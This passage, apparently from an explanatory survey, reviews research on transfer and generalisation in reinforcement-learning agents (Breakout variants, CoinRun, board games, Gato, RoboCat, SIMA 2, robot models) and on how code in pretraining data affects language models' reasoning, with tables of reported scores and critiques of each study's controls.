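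*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) compared two kinds of agent on altered versions of Breakout. A3C, like DQN, learns which actions lead to reward. A Schema Network learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens to a ball when it hits a wall, and searches for actions that these rules predict will earn points. It should therefore still work in a new layout as long as the physics stays the same.

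| Change to Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

*Average scores per episode reported by Kansky and colleagues, with no training on the changed versions.*

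The Schema Network scored 36.33 on standard Breakout, so the first two changes barely lowered its score. But the comparison is weak evidence about how well A3C transfers. A3C trained for only 200,000 frames, a tiny fraction of what DQN had in the previous experiment, and Kansky and colleagues report no score for it on standard Breakout. It may never have learned the game well enough to have much to transfer. The researchers also designed the Schema Network themselves, and it relies on a separate vision system to identify objects.

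Another experiment is better controlled, because both the Schema Network and A3C trained until they stopped improving. During training, bricks of six colours earned a point, bricks of two colours lost a point, and all were arranged randomly. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.77 points, while A3C averaged −3.80 from images alone and 1.55 with the object information. Scores varied a lot between episodes, but A3C showed no preference for either side.

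The most recent re-test, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used stronger agents and much longer training. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the console's memory to change how the games looked or to make them easier. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height by watching the paddle. One variation removes this cue by freezing the opponent whenever the ball is heading for the agent, which should make the game no harder.

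After training for 200 million frames per game, every type of agent lost a significant part of its score on variations of 17 games. IMPALA, the strongest agent, still averaged above the human expert level on the variations. It lost more than half its score on ten of a set of 15 variations, each from a different game. Human volunteers improved on 13 of the same 15 after practicing the original game for 10 to 15 minutes.

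The contrast with humans is smaller than these results suggest. Blüml and colleagues chose those 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the drops in score are not typical of all changes to a game. The volunteers also played each variation for 15 minutes and could learn as they went, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. The experiment does show that agents can reach superhuman scores by relying on cues that a person wouldn't need. Giving agents a list of objects instead of raw pixels nearly eliminated the drops caused by changes of colour, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores a lot. A3C's scores with object information in Breakout are consistent with this.

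### More training levels

In all of these tests, the agent had trained on a single version of the game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues varied the number of versions in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They built CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels in which the player has to reach a coin at the far end. They trained agents on anywhere from 100 levels to an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels. The agents used either the three-layer network from DQN or the larger one from IMPALA.

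| Training levels | DQN's network: training levels | DQN's network: new levels | IMPALA's network: training levels | IMPALA's network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

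*Percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs by Cobbe and colleagues.*

Every agent trained for 256 million steps regardless of how many levels it had, so the improvement on new levels must come from the variety of levels rather than extra practice. With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The larger network needed about 4,000 levels to get close to its best score, and the smaller one was still improving at 16,000.

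The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68% of new ones, and reaching 99% took 128,000 training mazes. Regularisation can partly make up for having fewer levels. Dropout, weight penalties and randomly masking parts of the image all improved scores on new levels for agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Making some of the agent's actions random during training helped more than any of these, perhaps because a memorised sequence of moves fails when random actions interrupt it.

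CoinRun's levels all have the same rules and goal, so generalising to new levels is generalisation within one domain. The results don't show how many different games an agent would need to train on to play an unfamiliar one.

### Board games with different boards and rules

An ordinary AlphaZero-style network can't run on a board of a different size, because its last layers are built for a fixed number of squares. Soemers and colleagues avoided this with a network that applies the same small filters at every position on the board. They also matched the inputs by meaning, so that the weights for the first player's pieces in one game were used for the first player's pieces in another. They trained one model per game variant for 20 hours. Each model then played 300 games of another variant against the model trained on that variant. A win rate of 50% would mean that the transferred model was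 as good as its opponent.

Skill often transferred between board sizes, especially from small to large. A model trained on 9×9 Hex won every game on the 19×19 board, while the 19×19 model won none on the 9×9 board. This result exaggerates how well the skill transfers, because games on small boards are shorter and need less computation, so the 9×9 model completed more rounds of training in its 20 hours. The results for Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, were less extreme. On the 19×19 board, the 9×9 model won 19% of its games and the 15×15 model won 66%.

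Changing the shape of the board was much more damaging. In Breakthrough, models that moved between square and hexagonal boards won less than 3% of their games in either direction. Changing the goal could be even worse. In Hex, a player wins by connecting two sides of the board, and in Misère Hex the player who connects them loses. The board, pieces and legal moves are identical, but neither model won any games of the other variant. The tree search had the correct rules and simulated 800 continuations per move, so the agents could predict exactly what each move would do to the board. They lost because their networks had learned to judge positions in a game with the opposite goal.

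Without further training, most models won close to 0% of their matches in a distinct game they hadn't been trained on. One exception was a model trained on Minishogi, a small version of shogi, which won 97% of its matches in full shogi.

Even a model that fails before fine-tuning can be a useful starting point. The model trained on the smallest hexagonal Breakthrough board won no games on the standard 8×8 board, but it won 95% after 20 hours of fine-tuning there. By then it had trained for 40 hours in total, while its opponent had trained for 20, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

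Fine-tuned models had extra training, so their failures are stronger evidence of negative transfer. Models transferred to Hex from Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, often had win rates far below 50% even after fine-tuning. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may be too different, and that ties may also contribute, since they are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. In games about completing a line of pieces, fine-tuned models often did better than models trained only on the target game and never did much worse. A later summary, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024), covers 150 pairs of variants in both directions and again reports many successes and some negative transfer.

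### One network for several games

Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) tried to build transfer into training. In *Actor-Mimic*, they trained a single network to imitate expert agents on several Atari games. They report that the features it learned sped up learning on new games, where it had no expert to copy.

*Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) describes a way to learn tasks in sequence without forgetting. After each task, the method freezes the trained network and adds a new one that takes the frozen network's features as input. But as Kansky and colleagues point out, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of tasks. On a set of 3D maze tasks called Labyrinth, progressive networks showed more positive transfer than the alternatives, though less on easy levels full of rewards. One alternative, which couldn't learn new low-level visual features, showed negative transfer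 on those levels because the objects to collect changed from task to task.

Visual similarity between games was not always enough for transfer. In *PathNet* (2017), ordinary fine-tuning between three Labyrinth games was on average no faster than learning from scratch. When Kansky and colleagues put a wall in the middle of the Breakout screen, a progressive network trained on the standard game also needed a lot of retraining.

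In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one set of weights on many tasks at once, using DMLab-30 and Atari-57. They report positive transfer between tasks on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a 3D environment with the same first-person view and physics. On Atari-57, a set of 57 Atari games with little in common, the shared network did much worse than separate networks for each game.

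Differences in scoring may account for part of the loss on Atari. After 100 million frames, Farebrother and colleagues' DQN agents scored about 32 in Freeway and nearly 14,000 in Hero. If one network learns both, errors in the game with larger or more frequent rewards can dominate the updates to the shared weights. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) addresses this by rescaling each game's learning targets so that each has a similar influence on training. Rescaling removes one source of conflict between games without making them more similar.

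### Why so little carried over

A lack of shared visual or causal structure may explain failed transfer between many pairs of Atari games, but it can't explain the failures within a single game. Freeway's modes have the same road and chicken, and Hex and Misère Hex differ only in who wins. Similarity helps, as the results for board size and DMLab-30 suggest, but only if the network learned something that remains useful after the change.

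The number of training environments is a better-supported explanation for poor generalisation, because Cobbe and colleagues varied it directly and scores on new levels rose as it increased. An agent trained on only one version of a game can't learn which features stay the same in other versions. The results also show that poor generalisation isn't inherent in learning from reward, since the same algorithm went from solving 67% of new levels to 98% when it had unlimited training levels.

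A related explanation is that agents could earn the reward without learning anything more abstract. In Pong, watching the opponent's paddle earns as many points as watching the ball, so nothing in training favours the ball. The two explanations overlap because a shortcut that works in one version of a game will often fail in another, so shortcuts earn less reward when training is more varied. The Schema Network fits this account, as its rules had to predict what objects would do and not just which actions earned reward. But it also had a good deal of structure built in, so its success can't be credited to the training objective alone.

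The role of random starting weights is the hardest to judge. Fine-tuned agents often did better than agents that started from random weights, but they had been pretrained on only one closely related game. A proper test of the explanation would be to train two agents on the same single game, one with broad pretraining and one without, and compare them on altered versions of it. The human volunteers are the closest match to the agent with broad pretraining, since they had practised for only a few minutes but already had a lifetime's experience of moving objects and of games.

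## Gato and other agents trained on many control tasks

DeepMind's Gato allowed a more direct test of whether broad pretraining helps an agent learn something new. Gato is a single neural network that uses the same weights to play Atari games, move simulated robots, stack blocks with a real robot arm, caption images and chat. DQN and AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how Gato was built and how well it adapted to tasks left out of its training.

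### One sequence for every task

Gato is a transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters. It works like a language model, so Reed and colleagues had to convert every observation and action into tokens:

- Text becomes word pieces numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Images become patches of 16 × 16 pixels, in reading order. A small network turns each patch straight into a vector, so patches have no numbers.
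- Button presses and other discrete values become integers from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint angles, torques and other continuous values go onto a scale from −1 to 1, with 1,024 equal bins numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

For example, a torque of 0.5 lies three quarters of the way along the scale. It falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. Sensor readings can be much larger than 1, so Gato first compresses them with

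F(x) = sgn(x) × log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601)

which turns a reading of 1 into 0.45 and a reading of 10 into 0.68.

Each time step in a control task consists of the observation tokens, a separator and the action tokens. When Gato controls a game or robot, it produces the action tokens one at a time. A program converts them back into a button press or a torque, and the game or robot returns the next observation.

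The training data covered 604 tasks, made up of 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images. Most of the control data came from specialist reinforcement learning agents, and Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that scored at least 80% of what the expert could achieve. Gato learned by imitation, with a loss that counted errors in predicting text and the experts' actions but not images or sensor readings. This objective doesn't directly reward a world model, so training encouraged Gato to learn how its surroundings behave only where that helped it predict an expert's next action.

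Tasks in the same domain can look identical at the start, so Gato needs a prompt to show which one to perform. A quarter of its training sequences began with part of another episode of the same task, and at test time it received part of a successful demonstration. A demonstration could in principle also let Gato perform a new task without further training, but its context held only 1,024 tokens, sometimes just a few time steps, and early tests on new tasks showed no significant benefit. Reed and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network to test transfer.

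### Four held-out tasks

The transfer experiment used four tasks that Reed and colleagues had removed from the pretraining data. In the first, the agent swings a pole upright on a moving cart, and in the second a simulated robot arm does an assembly task. The third is to collect apples in the right order in a 3D environment, and the fourth is the Atari game Boxing. To save computing power, they used a smaller version of the network with 364 million parameters, and compared four starting points:

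- pretraining on all the data;
- pretraining only on other tasks from the same domain;
- pretraining only on text and images, with no control data;
- random weights, with no pretraining ("scratch").

They then fine-tuned each model on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of the held-out task.

| Held-out task | Domain | Best starting point | Text and images only, against scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
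| Cart and pole | DeepMind Control Suite | All data, then same domain | No benefit |
| Assembly | Meta-World | All data, then same domain by a smaller margin | Worse |
| Apples in order | DeepMind Lab | Same domain, with no gain from adding the rest | Better |
| Boxing | Atari | Scratch | Worse |

*Results described by Reed and colleagues, who plot the scores as curves.*

These results reflect two kinds of transfer. The gap between same-domain pretraining and training from scratch measures transfer between tasks within one domain, such as from other Control Suite tasks to the cart and pole. The gap between pretraining on all data and pretraining on same-domain data measures transfer from other domains. Data from other domains helped on the cart and pole and on assembly, but made no visible difference on apple collecting, where the same-domain model already scored close to the maximum of 19.

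Even the gain on the cart may not have come from a distant domain. Gato's training data included four versions of the Control Suite, two of them with randomised joints and limbs. If the same-domain model was trained on only one version, some of the advantage of "all data" came from additional data from the same simulator.

Reed and colleagues attribute the mixed effect of text and images to what the agent sees. In the cart and assembly tasks it receives only numbers, so captioned photographs are little help. The 3D environment looks fairly natural, so skills from image captioning could be useful there. They suggest that Boxing gained nothing because its screen looks so unlike the other data. This explanation fits the poor transfer between Atari games in earlier work, but it is a guess made after seeing the result, and they held out only one task per domain. They repeated the fine-tuning with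 three random selections of demonstrations, but their scores don't account for differences between pretraining runs.

### Stacking blue on green

A robot experiment produced the largest gap in favour of pretraining. In all of Gato's block-stacking data, the robot arm put a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of a person steering the arm to put the blue block on a green one, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned the full-size Gato on them. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a model trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in 1 of 200 (0.5%). That model usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

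Pretraining clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show that training on many domains did. Gato had already trained on about 387,000 successful stacks in simulation and 15,000 on the real robot, so it may have needed only that data, not the Atari games or text. Its fine-tuning data also included some simulated demonstrations of the new task, which raised its score.

An experiment in the paper's appendix separates these explanations better. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned the 364-million-parameter model to stack unfamiliar shapes in simulation, again from several starting points. The model pretrained only on stacking data did best overall. A model pretrained only on the Control Suite also beat the one pretrained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on many demonstrations. Pretraining on more domains seems to have done more harm than good on this task, at least at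 this model size.

### Why performing many tasks is not transfer

Gato is best known for scoring at least half as well as the expert it imitated on each of more than 450 tasks, on a scale where random actions score zero. But an agent could do this without any transfer. For example, a system could contain 604 separate networks, one per training task, and use the opening tokens to pick the right one. It could perform every task, but nothing learned on one task would affect another. Gato's shared weights allow both transfer and interference, and counting tasks can't distinguish between them. That requires comparing Gato with a similar network trained on less of the data.

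Reed and colleagues made one such comparison by training a network of Gato's full size on 51 Atari games and nothing else. This specialist beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. In the seven games where the specialist fell short, the experts that produced its training data were also below the human average.

*A Generalist Agent* attributes Gato's lower Atari scores to its limited capacity, because the model had to be small enough to control a robot in real time. The training budget is another possible cause. The main Atari dataset made up 9.5% of Gato's training mix, so if the specialist trained for as many steps, it trained on about ten times as much of that data. Any help that Gato's other tasks gave it on Atari was too small to bring its scores up to the specialist's.

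Gato may have benefited from transfer even where it scored below agents trained on a single task. On the hardest level of BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks in a grid world, Gato scored 75%, while two published agents trained only on that level scored 77% and 90%. However, those agents had a million demonstrations, while Reed and colleagues collected 100,000 per level for Gato. Training on the other levels might explain how Gato nearly matched the weaker agent with a tenth of the data, but so might a better architecture.

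Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) object in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* that Gato was trained only on near-optimal play and needs an expert demonstration as a prompt. In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), several of whom had also worked on Gato, describe its robot skills as limited and note that most of its data came from outside robotics.

Reed and colleagues had already addressed some of this. They found that filtering for good episodes worked well, and they used prompts because Gato had no other way to identify the task. They also acknowledged that no web-scale dataset of control tasks existed, and suggested learning from online game videos, although these don't record which buttons the player pressed. An experiment by Lee and colleagues partly supports the filtering. Keeping only the top 10% of Atari episodes improved an agent that learned by plain imitation,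 as Gato did, but Lee and colleagues' own method worked better with all the data, including the poor play.

### Transfer between tasks

That method, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, can learn from bad play without copying it. The network predicts the total future reward as well as the next action. During a game, it first samples a reward target, favouring high values, and then chooses an action that fits the target. Lee and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter network on 41 Atari games, using recordings of DQN agents at every stage of learning. It reached 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the recorded play. Specialists trained on single games still did better, so this result, like Gato's, isn't evidence that the games helped each other.

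The better test of transfer used five held-out games, including Pong and Space Invaders. Several pretrained models, fine-tuned on 1% of the data for each new game, all beat a model trained from scratch on the same data. The main comparison is flawed because the from-scratch model used CQL, a different learning method from the decision transformer. But one of the pretrained models also used CQL, and it still beat the from-scratch model, which is better evidence that training on the other 41 games helped.

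This seems to conflict with the Boxing result, where pretraining did not help Gato. Differences in training may explain the conflict. The Lee model was pretrained only on Atari and fine-tuned on a million steps of mixed play per game, whereas Gato was fine-tuned on at most 1,000 of an expert's best episodes. Boxing may also be an unusual game, and neither study ran enough pretraining seeds to rule out luck.

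RoboCat, a successor to Gato for robot arms, provides a more controlled comparison between tasks. It has Gato's architecture but receives a picture of the finished task instead of a demonstration. Unlike Gato, it also learns to predict what the camera will see five steps later, so its training directly rewards modeling the consequences of its actions. Adding this prediction task improved its performance.

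Bousmalis and colleagues trained the full RoboCat on 240 tasks and a restricted version of the same size on 98 of them, all of which involved stacking or building. The full version did better on those 98 tasks. It also adapted better to putting fruit into a bowl and taking it out, which neither version had been trained to do, although only the full version had been trained to lift real fruit and vegetables.

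The extra tasks in this additive comparison included more stacking, so the result shows transfer between fairly similar manipulation tasks. It does not measure transfer between distant domains.

Comparisons between RoboCat and Gato are harder to interpret. On the blue-on-green task, the restricted RoboCat succeeded 88% of the time and Gato 60% after fine-tuning on the same 500 demonstrations. But Gato had never trained with those blocks, which may have put it at a disadvantage. On a standard stacking benchmark, RoboCat averaged 80%, Gato 78% and a specialist stacking agent 79%. Although the averages are close, RoboCat beat Gato by 29 points on one set of blocks and lost by 28 on another.

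Experiments with a more recent robot model show how the amount of target data changes the benefit of joint training. *Being-H0.5* (2026) describes a model that takes in images and text and controls many kinds of robot. The BeingBeyond Team tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of tasks, using only five demonstrations per task. They trained a separate model on each suite and a joint model on all four. They did this twice, starting once from a general vision-language model and once from a model with further pretraining on human and robot movements.

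| LIBERO suite | General model: separate | General model: joint | Movement pretraining: separate | Movement pretraining: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.2 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| Object | 83.6 | 94.6 | 91.4 | 90.2 |
| Goal | 75.0 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 85.4 |
| Long | 65.8 | 71.4 | 66.8 | 76.0 |
| Average | 77.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 85.1 |

*Percentage of successful attempts with all parameters trainable, from two experiments in Being-H0.5.*

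Joint training raised the average by 6.9 points when it started from the general model and by 3.3 points when it followed movement pretraining. The joint models had four times as many demonstrations in total, so part of the gain may come from less overfitting rather than from a skill the suites share.

With the full training data, the benefit disappeared. The team trained one model on both LIBERO and RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, for twice as many steps as a model trained on either alone. The joint model scored 97.6% on LIBERO, against 98.9% for the specialist, and 53.3% on RoboCasa, against 53.9%. RoboCasa, unlike LIBERO, left plenty of room for improvement. Within RoboCasa, joint training raised success at picking up and placing objects from 36% to 40%, but lowered it on a mixed group of other tasks from 57.6% to 52%. The two experiments pair different tasks, so the amount of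 data may not be the only reason for the change. Still, the change fits Hernandez and colleagues' finding that the benefit of pretraining for Python models shrank as the amount of Python data grew.

### Transfer between robot bodies

Robots differ in their joints, hands and sensors, so the same command can produce different movements on two machines. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combined 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot body, or embodiments. Earlier work had often used special techniques to make data from different bodies more alike, but this project trained directly on the mixture and reported positive transfer. This suggests that the benefit of extra data can outweigh interference from differences between bodies.

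Bousmalis and colleagues trained RoboCat on two kinds of arm with simple grippers, the Sawyer and the Panda. They then tested the restricted version on a KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand and twice as many controllable movements. Without training on the new arm, it never succeeded, which is unsurprising because the inputs and outputs had a different format. After fine-tuning, it lifted a gear in 69% of attempts. The full version reached 56% with 500 demonstrations and 86% with 1,000.

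Some skill seemed to carry over between the two familiar arms without fine-tuning. In simulation, the restricted RoboCat could stack one set of blocks with the Sawyer arm after seeing that set only with the Panda, though its practice with other blocks on the Sawyer may have been enough for this. When tested on stacking blue on green, a task it had not seen on either simulated arm, it succeeded with the Panda but not with the Sawyer.

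*Being-H0.5* treats the human hand as one more body. Its pretraining data contains 16,000 hours of video of people using their hands, 14,000 hours of robot demonstrations from 30 kinds of robot, and 5,000 hours of general image and text data. To reduce conflicts, it gives each kind of movement its own slot in a common format. Two robots with the same arm but different hands share the slots for the arm and have separate slots for the hands.

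They tested the model on five real robots, with 30 to 60 minutes of demonstrations for each task. The person scoring each attempt didn't know which model was in control. They compared specialists, each fine-tuned for one robot, with a generalist fine-tuned for all five. They also trained versions of both without the movement pretraining.

With pretraining, the generalist did slightly worse than the specialists in most categories but better in several settings where the robots' tasks overlapped. Without pretraining, it did much worse than the specialists. The paper interprets this as a sign that pretraining enables positive transfer between robots. A more cautious reading is that pretraining removed most of the harm from joint training. If a generalist usually does slightly worse than a specialist, the other robots' data has not helped it on balance, though using one generalist avoids having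 to maintain five models.

On a humanoid robot called Adam-U, the generalist also occasionally completed tasks it had seen only on other robots, such as opening a drawer and turning over a package to scan it. It had trained on Adam-U with different tasks, so only the combination of robot and task was new. The paper reports that the success rate was lower than on trained combinations and the movements were less precise. It attributes the result to the shared format and joint training, but there was no control experiment to test this.

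Movement pretraining also helped more when less of the model could be trained. In the five-demonstration LIBERO tests, with one suite at a time, it raised average success from 51.3% to 77.1% when the parts that process language and images were frozen, but only from 77.2% to 81.8% when every parameter was trainable. Training all the weights seems to make up much of the difference without the pretraining. Because the pretraining mixed human video with robot demonstrations, these figures don't show how much the human video contributed.

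### From web text and images to control

Training on text and images helped with only one of Gato's four held-out control tasks, an early sign of how unreliable such transfer can be. RoboCat's baselines provide similar evidence. Bousmalis and colleagues tried 59 vision models pretrained on large image collections, selected the two best, and fine-tuned them on each robot task separately. On unfamiliar tasks, these models did very poorly even with 1,000 demonstrations, while RoboCat did well with 500. Training on other robot tasks was apparently much more useful than training on images. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the vision models were smaller and had a different design, and RoboCat's own image encoder had trained partly on ordinary photographs.

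The evidence for transfer is stronger when the model plans what to do and another system controls the movement. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) fed camera images and robot sensor readings into a large language model alongside text. They report that knowledge from images and language carried over to planning for robots. According to the survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), training on both web and robot data produced better results than training on single tasks.

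PaLM-E outputs text, such as an instruction to take a bag of chips from a drawer, and separate controllers carry it out. Web text contains a lot of information about where people keep things and the order in which they do tasks, so it plausibly helps with this kind of planning, but it contains much less about how hard to close a gripper. The comparison with single-task training adds both web data and other robot tasks, so the benefit can't be attributed to the web data alone.

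SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent for 3D video games, combines game-playing with more general skills in one network. It takes images of the screen as input and produces keyboard and mouse commands as text. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), its developers fine-tuned a version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, on recordings of people playing games. They kept some of Gemini's original training data in the mix, which they found crucial for preserving abilities such as dialogue and reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check.

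In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human players. SIMA 2 had the benefit of Gemini's pretraining, whereas SIMA 1 had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay. But SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning and an additional game in its training set, so the overall comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

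SIMA 2's responses to unusual instructions are better evidence of transfer. All the gameplay data was in English, yet the agent could follow commands in French, German and Mandarin. Its ability to understand these languages must have come from Gemini's pretraining. It could also go to a house "colored like a ripe tomato" after inferring that this meant the red one. These are selected examples without success rates. They show transfer in understanding instructions, but the agent could have learned the movements from the gameplay data.

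The developers tested the agent on two games held out from both the gameplay data and the reinforcement learning. They chose Minecraft partly to find out how much Gemini's existing knowledge of the game would help, since the web has extensive descriptions and images of it. The other was ASKA, a Viking survival game that first became available in June 2024, so Gemini had probably seen much less about it. *SIMA 2* reports robust generalisation to new environments. ASKA's rules and appearance were new to the agent, but it had already practised gathering resources, crafting, building and fighting in other games.

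## Code in pretraining data and reasoning outside programming

Developers commonly include code in pretraining data, even for models that aren't meant for programming. According to *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025), code made up 4.5% of the mix for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. Code makes a model better at programming, and many developers believe it also improves reasoning in general. If they are right, training on a narrow, formal domain helps with much of what people use language models for.

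### From a conjecture to a first test

Fu, Peng and Khot proposed an early version of the idea in a 2022 essay about the sources of ChatGPT's abilities. According to Petty and colleagues' summary, they speculated that code was at least partly responsible for the improvement between two generations of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. They singled out improvements in complex reasoning, sensitivity to connections across long texts, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

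Training on code could plausibly improve reasoning outside programming, because a program may set a variable on one line and use it fifty lines later, and each step depends on the ones before. But comparing finished models can't test this, because companies often don't disclose their training data and two generations of a model differ in many ways besides the amount of code. Such comparisons have also produced conflicting results. Petty and colleagues cite one that found code improved models' ability to track objects in a story, and another that found no benefit on tests from cognitive psychology.

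In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on about 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with PanGu, an existing model of the same size trained on 100 gigabytes of text alone.

| Test | Text only | Text and code |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 40.9 |
| Chinese law exam | 27.0 | 28.7 |
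| Science questions | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| Inference between sentences (OCNLI) | 41.7 | 40.5 |
| Inference between sentences (CMNLI) | 45.1 | 43.5 |
| Reading comprehension (DuReader) | 15.3 | 8.7 |

*Scores reported by Ma and colleagues. DuReader is an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers.*

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Ma and colleagues' claim that code improves general reasoning "almost without negative transfer on other tasks". The logic scores match 8 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so the model probably gained one correct answer. The science score rose by 0.1 points, and the reading comprehension score fell by almost half.

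The unequal data volume that Petty and colleagues pointed out (about 42 against 26.5 billion tokens) also confounds the comparison, and there was no text-only baseline of the same total size. The two models also had different numbers of attention heads, slightly different optimiser settings and different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). PanGu's vocabulary had 40,000 entries and the code model's had 130,044, so the token counts aren't strictly comparable. Any of these differences could account for gains of a few points.

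Ma and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought reasoning by giving both models a worked explanation with each question. The code model's lead grew from 0.1 to 1.5 points on science but shrank from 3.9 to 3.3 points on analogies. Because the researchers supplied the explanations, the test measured how well the models could use an explanation, not whether they could produce one.

Ma and colleagues got mixed results when they added code only while fine-tuning PanGu to follow instructions. Scores rose on logic and law but fell on science and analogies. The team recommended adding code during pretraining instead.

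### Controlling the amount of data

Aryabumi and colleagues trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters, mostly to find out how code affects tasks other than programming. Their main experiment compared four ways of training the smaller model:

- text only;
- half text and half code throughout;
- a start on half text and half code, followed by 200 billion tokens of text;
- a start on code alone, followed by 200 billion tokens of text.

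On 11 tests of reasoning in natural language, a model trained on half code scored 3.2% higher than a text-only model. A model that started on a mix of code and text before moving to a text phase scored 8.2% higher, and one that started on code before moving to a text phase scored 8.8% higher. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a score of 50 to about 54. The text phase for the last two models still contained 10% code, to avoid too sudden a change.

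Aryabumi and colleagues call the model that started on a mix of code and text their best variant, because it also did about 4% better than the text-only model on factual questions. It's less clear whether starting on pure code reduces a model's factual knowledge, because the paper's percentages are inconsistent. In one comparison, the mixed start did 21% better than the code start on these questions, but two other percentages imply a gap of only 4%.

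A simpler experiment varied the share of code while keeping the total at 200 billion tokens. Reasoning scores were highest at 25% code, 3.4% above the text-only model. They stayed at or above the text-only level up to 75% code, but were 18.3% lower with code alone. Factual knowledge scores fell by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% with no text at all. These losses are unsurprising, since adding code to a fixed total means removing text. The reasoning gain at 25% is better evidence that code helps, because that model was trained on a quarter less text than the text-only model.

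Code also helped at the end of pretraining, when developers often switch to a small amount of high-quality data. A final phase with 20% code improved reasoning by 3.6% compared with skipping the phase, while the same phase without code did not improve reasoning.

Petty and colleagues used a smaller model, with 374 million parameters, but trained five copies for each mix and ran both fixed-budget and additive comparisons. They mainly studied compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. In one test, they fine-tuned a model to translate English sentences into logical formulas. The training sentences might use "hedgehog" only as an object, while a test sentence uses it as the subject. Harder test items put a whole phrase in a new position.

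More code improved results on this kind of test. On the harder items in a version with simplified formulas, the fitted trend implies that going from no code to all code would raise accuracy by 14.7 points under a fixed budget and 16.5 points in the additive design. In the additive design, the models with code also beat text-only models trained on the same total number of tokens, so extra training can't explain the gain.

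Petty and colleagues found that the improvement came from putting the right words in the right roles in the formulas. Learning to close brackets does not explain it, because code made almost no difference to how often the formulas had balanced brackets. Code also improved multiple-choice arithmetic, especially with longer numbers, although under a fixed budget accuracy peaked at 40–50% code.

Other abilities got worse as the share of code rose. Accuracy fell on turning active English sentences into passive ones, a task that also requires compositional generalisation. Scores also fell on general knowledge, what a speaker implies, the shared parts of words, and reasoning about imaginary situations. These losses appeared even in the additive design, where the models kept all their text, so missing text can't fully explain them. The code seems to have interfered with what the models learned from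 the text.

Petty and colleagues found that code in pretraining data made results more spread out across all the tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests. They compared these trends with those in randomly shuffled data. For multiple-choice tasks under a fixed budget, code significantly increased the variation between tasks and the gains on the tasks that benefited most, but the change in the average was not statistically significant. They still describe code as helpful on balance, which seems too strong.

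### Code before mathematics

Another experiment, from 2024, tested whether training on code prepares a language model for mathematics. A model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained further on 150 billion tokens of mathematics, in some cases along with 400 billion tokens of code or general text.

| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K with Python | MATH with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
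| General text, then mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 6.7 |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 9.4 |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 |

*Percentage of problems solved. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. In the last two columns, the model could write Python programs to find the answer.*

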